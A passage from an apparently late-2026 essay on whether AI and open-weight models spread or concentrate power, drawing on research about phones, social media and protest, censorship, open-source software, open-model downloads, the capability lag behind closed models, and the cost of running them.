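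Rogaway says academics look for flaws in encryption so that designers and users learn what is unsafe. After researchers published attacks on WEP, an early method of protecting Wi-Fi, the industry replaced it. He says intelligence agencies keep the flaws they find secret so that they can read other people's messages. Anthropic and OpenAI have done something in between. They warned everyone and pointed to a safe replacement, but only they and those they have told know exactly what is wrong.

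Something similar happened in the 1970s, when the NSA and IBM knew of a powerful code-breaking method, differential cryptanalysis, that academics did not publish until about 1990. Until then, the public used ciphers without knowing what the NSA could do. This time, the discovery came from tests of AI models that the public cannot rent or download.

Encryption can therefore be free to everyone while its security depends on what a few organizations know. A citizen can copy the same encryption software a government uses, but may not know whether someone has learned to break it. If the strongest models keep finding flaws in encryption first, their owners will have a period in which they could read what others believe is private, or decide who gets a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.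 Those safeguards would protect the public from misuse by the companies' customers, but would leave the companies with an ability those customers lack.

The advantage may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately, and they note that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Publishing the methods now would let independent experts check the danger, but it would also help attackers before most systems had changed. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to delay publication, though outsiders have to trust the companies and the US government to judge how long the delay should be.

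In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI code breaking had arrived at an ideal time, because the world was already choosing and adopting new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). If AI systems attack the candidate algorithms now and fail, people will have better grounds for trusting those algorithms. Green also allowed for a worse outcome, in which AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that public-key encryption could rest on.

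The replacement standards are public, so any government, company or volunteer project can adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A small hospital with old equipment may have to wait for its suppliers, and most people will get the new encryption when the companies that make their phones and apps release updates.

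## The internet and open-source software

Encryption keeps conversations private, but people who want to challenge a government or a large company also need to find each other and reach an audience. Mobile phones and the internet let billions of people do both, and economists have compared protest and voting in places that got a signal earlier with places that got one later. Governments also gained new ways to watch and silence people, and a few companies came to own the sites where people spend much of their time online. Open-source software is more similar to open-weight models than the internet is, and the signatories of Microsoft's July letter rely on it as a precedent.

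### Phones, social media and protest

Places with internet access often differ from places without it in income and education, which also affect politics, so comparing the two can mislead. Cause can also run the other way, if people join a social network because a protest has started. In *Facebook Causes Protests*, Fergusson and Molina (2019) tried to avoid both problems by studying what happened when Facebook added new languages. Protests increased in countries where people spoke those languages.

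In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) used lightning to study whether mobile phones affected protest in Africa between 1998 and 2012. Most new phone networks in that period carried calls and texts but very little of the web. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in areas where lightning was frequent. Lightning had no relation to protest before mobile phones were available, which suggests that any later link came through the phones.

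In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, Manacorda and Tesei report that mobile phones increased protest during economic downturns but had no effect when the economy was doing well. When economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on how they measured protest. The effect was larger in undemocratic countries and where the state had captured the traditional media. Survey data suggest that about half of the effect came from better information and half from better coordination.

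Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied how the social network VK affected protests against election fraud in December 2011. Their data covered 625 Russian cities, many of which had protests. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and the first users were mostly students there. They attracted friends and relatives at home, so a city that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there had more VK users in 2011. Having 10% more users raised a city's chance of a protest by an estimated 4.6 percentage points and its number of protesters by an estimated 19%.

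In an *Online Corrigendum* (2023), the three economists reported that those figures relied on wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the right coordinates, their instrument was far too weak to support an estimate. They attribute this to a technical problem, since the corrected distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg are almost perfectly correlated and therefore hard to separate with their method. Using driving distances instead gives about 4 percentage points and 18%, close to the original results. But the margin of error for the number of protesters runs from about 1% to about 60%, and the finding is somewhat less convincing because they had to choose new controls after the old ones failed.

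VK probably helped people who were already angry to agree on a time and place to protest. It does not seem to have turned people against the government. If anything, the ruling party did better in cities with more users. Its effect on protests was larger in bigger cities, where coordination is harder. Large cities had fewer protests when users were divided between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud widely on both.

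Faster mobile internet reduced people's confidence in their national governments. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) used surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G was the first kind of phone network that let people browse freely and watch videos, and the study compared regions of the same country that got it at different times. In the average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade, which cut confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

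3G lowered confidence in government only where the government did not censor the internet. Confidence fell most where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. This suggests that people were learning something true about their rulers, though Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false news contributed to the decline.

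The same study also covered 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. The average region's gain in 3G coverage reduced the largest governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points and raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing, and turnout fell by 2 points. So 3G weakened whoever was in office, including populists once they governed, but it is less clear that voters gained more control.

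### What governments did with the same networks

If censorship can cancel the effect of 3G on opinion, an autocrat has less reason to keep the internet out. Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, studied 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010 and found that those that censored the press more heavily expanded internet access more. An extra 10 points on a 100-point censorship scale was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more of the population online. That is a small difference, though on average only about 5% of the population in their data was online.

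Rød and Weidmann found no effect of internet access on moves toward democracy. Between 2006 and 2010, autocracies with below-median access had eleven moves toward democracy and none away from it. Those with above-median access had seven toward and eight away. These are raw counts from a short period, and rulers chose how fast to expand access, so the study is weaker evidence of causation than the work on lightning or VK. Its data also end just as the Arab uprisings were beginning.

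China shows in more detail how a government can tolerate a large online public. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13%. They were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of officials than praise, but they often removed posts about events that might bring crowds onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government.

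This fits the Russian result. If a social network threatens rulers mainly by helping people coordinate, censors can leave most complaints alone and concentrate on posts that might gather a crowd. The complaints may even help the central government by revealing which local officials people hate. In a 2017 study, King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government also fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of these posts praise the country or change the subject, and few argue with critics.

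A government at war with its own people can use its control of internet access to support violent repression. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, examined Syria, where most people connected through one state-owned provider. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief on the book that followed, Gohdes reports that the regime's violence tended to be highly targeted where it kept the internet on and monitored it, while more of its violence was indiscriminate where it slowed or cut the connection. Online surveillance mattered less in places where the regime had its own people on the ground, which suggests that it partly replaced informers.

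The Syrian regime chose when to cut the connection, often alongside an offensive, so the shutdowns may have coincided with the killing more than they caused it. They could still make the killing easier by disrupting the opposition's coordination and hiding atrocities. Iran shut down the internet for about a week in November 2019 while its security forces crushed mass protests. Internet access let Syrians organize and call for help, but it also made them easier for the regime to find.

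### Why protest can rise while rulers stay

Vladimir Putin won the presidential election of March 2012, three months after protests organized partly through VK, a platform the protesters did not own. In 2014 Durov lost control of VK to owners friendlier to the Kremlin. He said he had refused to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters.

The global record is also discouraging. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. More campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, but they were smaller. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010.

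Falling success rates do not prove that the internet weakened movements. The comparison with the 1990s may be unfair, because the Soviet collapse left many governments without a protector, and some campaigns of the late 2010s had not ended when Chenoweth counted. But there are good reasons to think that easier organizing helps less than it seems to. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studied protests in Turkey and Egypt, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that movements used to spend months arranging transport, food and leadership before a large march, and learned to make decisions together by doing so. A movement that fills a square in three days can skip that work, but may then be unable to negotiate, change tactics or survive arrests.

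Rulers also respond, so in the contest model a tool that adds to the protesters' effort raises their chance of success only if the government does not add enough effort to offset it. Governments control police, courts and budgets, and they can wait for a crowd to go home. Phones helped Africans protest in recessions, but protesters still had to persuade soldiers, officials or voters to stop supporting the government.

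Discontent sometimes leads to a change of government. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people who were already angry about corruption took to the streets. The police killed 19 people on the first day, the prime minister resigned on the second, and protesters then used the chat service Discord to discuss who should lead an interim government. In Madagascar a month later, similar protests brought down the president after an army unit changed sides, and the unit's colonel took power. Elections can also turn discontent into a change of government, without anyone having to persuade the army. Guriev and colleagues cite research finding that broadband helped end a corrupt coalition's 40-year monopoly on power in Malaysia.

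### How a few sites won most of the audience

Anyone can publish online, and many people expected this to break up the audiences of large media companies. Matthew Hindman, who studies the internet and politics at George Washington University, tested that idea with web traffic records in a 2011 study for the US communications regulator. He found 1,074 local news sites in the 100 largest American media markets, and only 17 had no connection to a newspaper or broadcaster. In a typical market, all the local news sites together received less than half a percent of page views.

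Hindman's *The Internet Trap* (2018) attributes this mainly to compounding growth. Suppose two sites start with 1,000 visitors, and one grows by 5% a month and the other by 4%. After ten years, the first has about 349,000 visitors and the second about 111,000. A small advantage in keeping visitors can therefore determine which site survives, and large companies can afford many such advantages.

Scale gives large websites advantages over small ones. When Google deliberately slowed its search results by between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, people made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches. A company with its own data centers near most of its users can avoid that loss, while a local newspaper usually cannot. Large sites can also test thousands of changes a year on their visitors, because even a tiny improvement is worthwhile when hundreds of millions of people see it.

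Social networks also benefit from network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join. Someone unhappy with Facebook can leave but can't take their friends along. Data gives large services another advantage. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, an American judge, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and it could use those queries to improve its results. Google had also paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers.

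In September 2025, about 3.5 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Google still handled around 90% of the world's searches. A citizens' group can reach far more people through these companies than it could with a photocopier in 1990, but the companies decide which posts most people see.

None of this is necessarily permanent. When Mehta ordered remedies in September 2025, he let Google keep its browser, partly because AI chatbots had become a serious alternative to search. He also required Google to share some search data with rivals. But most of the strongest chatbots come from a handful of companies, including Google.

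### What open-source software did for power

Open-source programs run most web servers and almost all large cloud systems. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimate that rewriting the most widely used programs once from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own versions, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, and companies would spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

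The larger figure overstates what open source saves, since few companies would write their own operating system and most would buy one. Without free code, thousands of firms would therefore depend on a few sellers of closed software, who would have the power to raise prices or refuse to supply a competitor.

Open-source software has let very small groups build very large services. WhatsApp had 32 engineers and 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014, and it ran on free software, including the FreeBSD operating system and the Erlang programming language. Its engineers could challenge the world's telephone companies with little money, but Facebook was already the largest social network, so the acquisition increased concentration.

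Hoffmann and colleagues found that 5% of developers created 96% of open-source software's estimated $8.8 trillion value. Large companies employ many of the people who maintain the biggest projects. According to the Linux Foundation's 2017 report on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, Intel's staff contributed 13% of recent changes, while developers known to be unpaid contributed about 8%. Companies pay for this work because they use the result, and sharing it costs them less than each writing their own.

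Smaller projects can be badly neglected. In 2014, researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies funded it only after the flaw had exposed their own customers.

Giving code away also means giving it to competitors. Elastic, which makes the search program Elasticsearch, earned money by selling services around it. Amazon began renting out its own hosted version in 2015. Elastic changed its license in 2021 to prevent this, so Amazon developed the last open version separately as OpenSearch. Elastic's revenue was about $1.5 billion in the year to April 2025. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $108 billion in 2024 and an operating profit of nearly $40 billion. Only part of that can be credited to open source,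 because much of it comes from renting out machines and from Amazon's own software. Still, customers who pay nothing for a program have more to spend on the computers that run it, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive more than 60% of what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure.

The Elasticsearch dispute supports both sides of the argument about open models. Because the code was open, its developer could not take it away from anyone, as supporters of open source promise. But the user best able to maintain a separate version was Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world.

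A company can also keep control of open-source software by owning the services people use with it. Anyone may copy Android, Google's phone operating system, but most customers want a phone with Google's app store. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser if they wanted the store. A maker of AI models could likewise publish its models' weights but still control the tools, accounts and payment systems that agents need.

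I think the precedent supports a narrower claim than the July letter's. Open source widely spread the ability to build software and kept a few sellers from controlling its basic parts. It did not prevent concentration among companies that owned data centers or had billions of users, and it probably made their growth cheaper.

### How an agent differs from a connection

Like printed pamphlets, the internet gives people information but leaves them to act on it. A tenant who finds the right housing law online still has to write to the landlord and keep track of deadlines. An AI agent can do much of that work. Its user also does not need an audience, as a blogger does to have much influence, because a correct appeal against an eviction can succeed with only one reader.

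Agents may also have weaker network effects than social media. Someone can switch between open models without persuading friends to switch too. The main obstacle would be the one Kapoor and colleagues describe, that a new agent has to learn its owner's habits from scratch.

Small users are at a greater disadvantage with AI agents than with the internet or open-source software, because each hour of an agent's work costs money. Once a person has a phone and a data plan, sending another message costs almost nothing, and running an open-source program on an ordinary laptop costs little more. A tenants' union and a property company can put up websites for about the same price, and the company can't make its site a thousand times more useful by spending a thousand times more on hosting. But an agent uses compute every time it works, so a user with more money can get more work done. If an hour costs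 $2, the union can buy 100 hours a month with $200, while the company can buy 100,000 hours with $200,000.

King and colleagues cited estimates that China used 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and at least 250,000 paid or directed commenters. A poorer government could not hire that many people, and any of them might leak a document or refuse an order. With enough compute, such a government could give agents much of the reading and writing that online repression requires.

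## Who makes open models and how far they trail closed ones

Anyone who wants to run an agent on their own machines needs somebody else to train a good model and publish it. In late 2026, only a few companies, most of them Chinese, publish models close to the frontier. Their best models trail the best closed models on sale by three to four months on general tests and about six months at hacking.

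### Two measures of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each competitor's market share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 1, and a market with many tiny competitors scores close to 0. Because the shares are squared, the largest competitors account for most of the score.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all the competitors. It is the average gap between the shares of two competitors picked at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all competitors have the same share and approaches 1 if one competitor among many has nearly everything.

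| Market | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers with 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| One developer with 70%, three with 10% each | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Four developers with 24% each, 96 others with equal parts of the last 4% | 0.23 | 0.92 |

The bottom row shows the first market after 96 newcomers enter and take a combined 4% of it. The HHI falls slightly because the leaders have lost a little share. The Gini coefficient jumps to 0.92 because most developers now have almost no share. On a website where anyone can upload a model, the Gini coefficient will almost always be high, so the HHI is a better guide to whether a few developers dominate.

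### Downloads from 2020 to 2025

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) applied both measures to Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team used its internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Raw download counts are a poor measure of use because software downloads many models automatically. For example, the program vLLM downloads a small model, OPT-125M, during routine testing, though hardly anybody uses that model. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. That removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. To track trends, they counted only downloads in a model's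 first year, since old software keeps downloading models long after people stop using them.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration in 2021 at about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. The two figures look swapped, since three companies with a combined 60% share can add at most 0.36 to the index.

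Concentration fell sharply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that volunteers adapted to thousands of artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%. Companies' share fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

In 2025 concentration began to rise again. Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, both Chinese, together had 14%.

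Many of the individuals and volunteers who make open models adapt ones that a company trained, so their rise is weaker evidence for the dispersal claim than it seems. A group called lmstudio-community, which converts models into formats that are easier to run, had 16.4% of downloads of recent models, more than any company. When someone downloads its version of a DeepSeek model, the ranking counts the download as the group's. The decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI is stronger evidence, because Longpre and colleagues measured it by crediting each adapted model to the developer of the original.

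These figures also cover much more than agents. Only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text. The median download had 406 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), which is far too weak for a capable agent. The average was 20.8 billion because a small share of downloads were of very large models.

Developers also became more secretive. Models with publicly available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, but about 39% by 2025. More users therefore depend on the original developer for the next version.

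### The rise of Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models, the kind of model that matters for agents. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. A year earlier, the American total was almost twice the Chinese one. If the three regions are treated as competitors, concentration rose slightly over that year, from an HHI of 0.39 to 0.45.

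One company, Alibaba, accounts for most of the Chinese total. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models. In February 2026, 69% of new adaptations started from a Qwen model.

A share that large would be more alarming for a closed model, whose seller could raise prices or cut off customers. Alibaba can do neither to someone who has already downloaded Qwen. It gains influence more slowly, through the biases it trains into the model and the many developers who have built products around Qwen and will want its successor.

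Lambert and Brand acknowledge that download counts can understate or overstate use. A company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers from its own copy, while an automated test may download the same model repeatedly. About three-quarters of downloads are of models under 10 billion parameters. Among models over 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Downloads indicate fairly well which models developers try, but they are poor evidence of how much work those models do or who benefits from it.

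### What OpenRouter's figures cover

OpenRouter's data comes closer to measuring how much work models do, because it counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Software developers send OpenRouter requests, and it passes each one to a company that hosts the model they want. Open models handled nearly a third of its tokens by late 2025, according to Business Standard (2026). In August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those, Mozilla found. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had led in number of requests for 51 weeks.

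Users of open models switch quickly, so a leading developer evidently cannot count on keeping them. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for phones, released a model in December 2025 that had 27% of those tokens a month later.

But OpenRouter records only the requests sent through it, so its figures leave out a person using the ChatGPT app, a bank with a direct contract with Anthropic, and a hospital running a model on its own machines. The service can send each request to the cheapest host, as the blog post *Open weights are quietly closing up* explains, so it probably attracts developers who care a lot about price. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it, partly because the figures lean toward models that are hard to get elsewhere.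 Open models may well lead among people who shop around, but these figures don't show that open models do most of the world's AI work.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first matched today's best open model. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, adds tests of particular skills, such as reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla estimated the lag from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on the same scale.

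The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI have measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI's results appear in Barry's study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
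| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long software tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The lag varies widely by task. Mozilla reports that the open model Kimi K3 beat closed models at building web pages and roughly tied with the best of them on command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5 beat it by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Closed models also did much better at finding scattered facts in a very long text, a skill an agent would need to prepare a lawsuit or a planning appeal. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on this, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

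Open models also seem to fall further behind as tasks get longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks, but only one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were secret. The lower figures in the table are therefore probably optimistic.

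The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An organization that is not allowed to use Chinese models therefore has to accept a lag of about six months.

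### What a lag of a few months means

METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If time horizons double every D months, and open models trail by L months, the closed models' time horizon is longer by a factor of:

2^(L / D)

Mozilla found that closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model's time horizon is about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as the best open model's. For example, when the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about 7 hours.

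In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can complete, were doubling faster, every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months ahead has a time horizon about 2.3 times as long (2^1.22). They found time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so a model 4.4 months behind would manage about 12 hours. Open models can therefore fall further behind in the length of tasks they can complete even if their lag in months stays the same.

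Whether open models are catching up also depends on the doubling time for closed models. Mozilla estimated that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months. If those of closed models double every 5.5 months, open models will draw level in about 11 months, but if they double every 3.6 months, the gap will slowly widen. The data are too noisy to settle this. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the estimated 12-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

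For many users the gap hardly matters. According to Mozilla, both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours, neither can do tasks over twelve, and only closed models can do those in between. The boundaries are less sharp in practice, because a model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time.

All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. Raschka points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and open models trail the version on sale by another three, the company is six months ahead of anyone using open weights. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, its model can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as open models can. This kind of lead can matter a great deal, since the models that found weaknesses in internet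 cryptography in December were unreleased.

### Distillation

The lag stays short partly because of distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them as worked solutions.

Distillation can also spread ability from one open model to another. DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, then released the resulting models. One of these, built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, about as many as R1. Many people who could not have run R1 got some of its ability this way.

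But distillation has limits as a source of open models. A developer still needs a strong base model to train, as *Open weights are quietly closing up* observes. It also needs access to the stronger model it is copying, so open developers would have less to train on if closed developers kept their best models for internal use or got much better at detecting customers who collect answers in bulk. Training on another model's answers can keep an open model close behind it, but is unlikely to be enough to overtake it.

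Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. A developer that publishes weights cannot see how most copies are used, so the privacy that makes open models attractive to activists also deprives developers of information they could use to improve the next model.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of open models' progress comes from distillation. If Amodei is right that distillation largely explains why Chinese models are close to the frontier, the curbs he wants would leave everyone who uses Chinese open models further behind, including people in countries that have no quarrel with either side.

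### The choice to publish

The supply of strong open models depends on a few companies' decisions. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gave a timeline of the most important releases. All four entries from February to August 2026 came from two Chinese companies, Z.ai (GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) and Moonshot (Kimi K3). Many others publish models, but Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes adoption as "brutally concentrated."

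Companies in similar positions can make different choices about releasing their models' weights. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba, the company behind the most popular open models, launched its best model, Qwen4-Max, the same month. It presented Qwen4-Max as a rival to the best American models but did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

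This was part of a longer trend. *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes Alibaba releasing more models first, or only, through its own service. Some licences have also become stricter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. DeepSeek, by contrast, made its terms more permissive. Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April without publishing the weights, but by October Lambert was listing Muse among the open-weight families, which suggests Meta had at least partly reversed that decision.

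Safety may give developers another reason to withhold models. Z.ai helped to write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance for companies like itself that was published in November. The framework lists the spread of power among the benefits of open weights, but it recommends that open developers respond to signs of dangerous abilities earlier than closed ones do, because a release can't be undone. A company that followed this advice would probably withhold more of its models as they became more capable.

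If every developer of strong open models stopped publishing, the existing open models would quickly fall further behind closed ones. A three-month lag would grow to fifteen months after a year. If the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, they could then handle tasks about 18 times as long as open models could. But one developer that kept publishing strong models could prevent this, because everyone can copy what it publishes. If Moonshot and Z.ai both stopped, a single strong release from Amazon, DeepSeek or a government would restore most of what users had lost.

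## Who can run open models and who earns from them

Kimi K3 is free to download, but the hardware to run it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Small users who want a strong open model usually have to rent it from a company with the right chips. Businesses still spend most of their AI money on a few closed models.

### From a download to a working agent

Someone who has downloaded a model still needs a machine with enough memory to hold it, a program to run it, a harness, and somebody to keep everything working. The software is often free. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running large models, are open source, and so are many harnesses. Most of the cost is in the machine and the upkeep.

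The memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one takes up:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

In November 2026 Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, described running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. At 4 bits each, its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, so it needs about 1,400 gigabytes, plus memory for the text it is processing.

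Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips (eight machines with eight chips each). This is for serving many customers, and the cloud company Northflank notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum. Much smaller setups work. AMD says one machine with eight of its MI355X chips can hold the model, because the chips have more than 2,300 GB of memory between them. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have only 1,128 GB, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a setup that needed two machines. ZimaSpace's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally* lists a four-machine setup for the older H100.

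Featherless AI estimates that the hardware for K3 costs $740,000, not counting an engineer to run it. The company rents out hosted models, so it has a reason to make buying look expensive, but K3 is still far too large for any home computer. Its smallest compressed version takes up 466 GB, so holding it would take fifteen of the largest consumer graphics cards, which have 32 GB each.

Mozilla used Artificial Analysis's general index of ability to compare the best models that people can run on different machines. The best open model of any size scored 3 points below the closed leader. The best model for a single server scored 10 points below the top, though this gap depends on the server, since AMD's can hold K3 itself. The best model for a single graphics card scored 23 points below the top. Hardware therefore limits people with one graphics card far more than developers' decisions to keep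 the best weights private.

Running the best open models has become more expensive. Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more in early 2025, and Featherless quotes more than three times as much for K3. But a given level of ability has become much cheaper. Mozilla found that the lowest price for using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. A group with little money can therefore do far more than it could in 2023, even if its richer opponents have moved further ahead.

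Personal devices are getting more expensive too, because the rush to build data centers for large AI models has made memory chips scarce. Memory limits the size of model that a phone or laptop can run, so the higher prices are making it harder for poorer people to run small models.

### Renting an open model

Anyone may host an open model, and competition between hosts keeps prices low. Between May and September 2025, OpenRouter users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, a summary of research for MIT's business school.

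Buying the hardware to run a strong open model makes financial sense mainly for heavy users, and small users pay far less by renting. If a host charges $3 per million tokens for K3, a tenants' union that uses 10 million tokens a day would pay about $11,000 a year. If the union instead bought the hardware for $740,000, it would need 68 years to recover the money, even if electricity were free and it needed no engineer. A property company that uses 500 million tokens a day would recover the same cost in about 16 months, provided the hardware could handle the load.

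A user can also rent chips and run the model on them, which gives more control than paying a host by the token. But cloud companies generally rent out these chips singly or in groups of eight. DigitalOcean, one such company, advises that the savings alone do not justify running K3 this way, and suggests doing so for reasons such as reliability or control over where data is kept.

A business that runs agents all day can save a lot of money by using an open model. Featherless describes a workload that would have cost about $150,000 a month with Anthropic's Claude Opus but cost $7,592 with the open model GLM-5.2 on four rented chips. These figures come from an advertisement, and few customers will save that much. A small group that pays $50 a month for Claude can save at most $50 a month, though even that may affect whether it uses an agent at all.

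People who rent open models can still face price rises. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled its prices for the text its models produce. This was the first rise in list prices by an open developer that Mozilla recorded. Competition from other hosts limits such increases.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three quarters of Google's share to chips it designed itself. These estimates do not cover every chip, but they show that ownership is concentrated and becoming more so.

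OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

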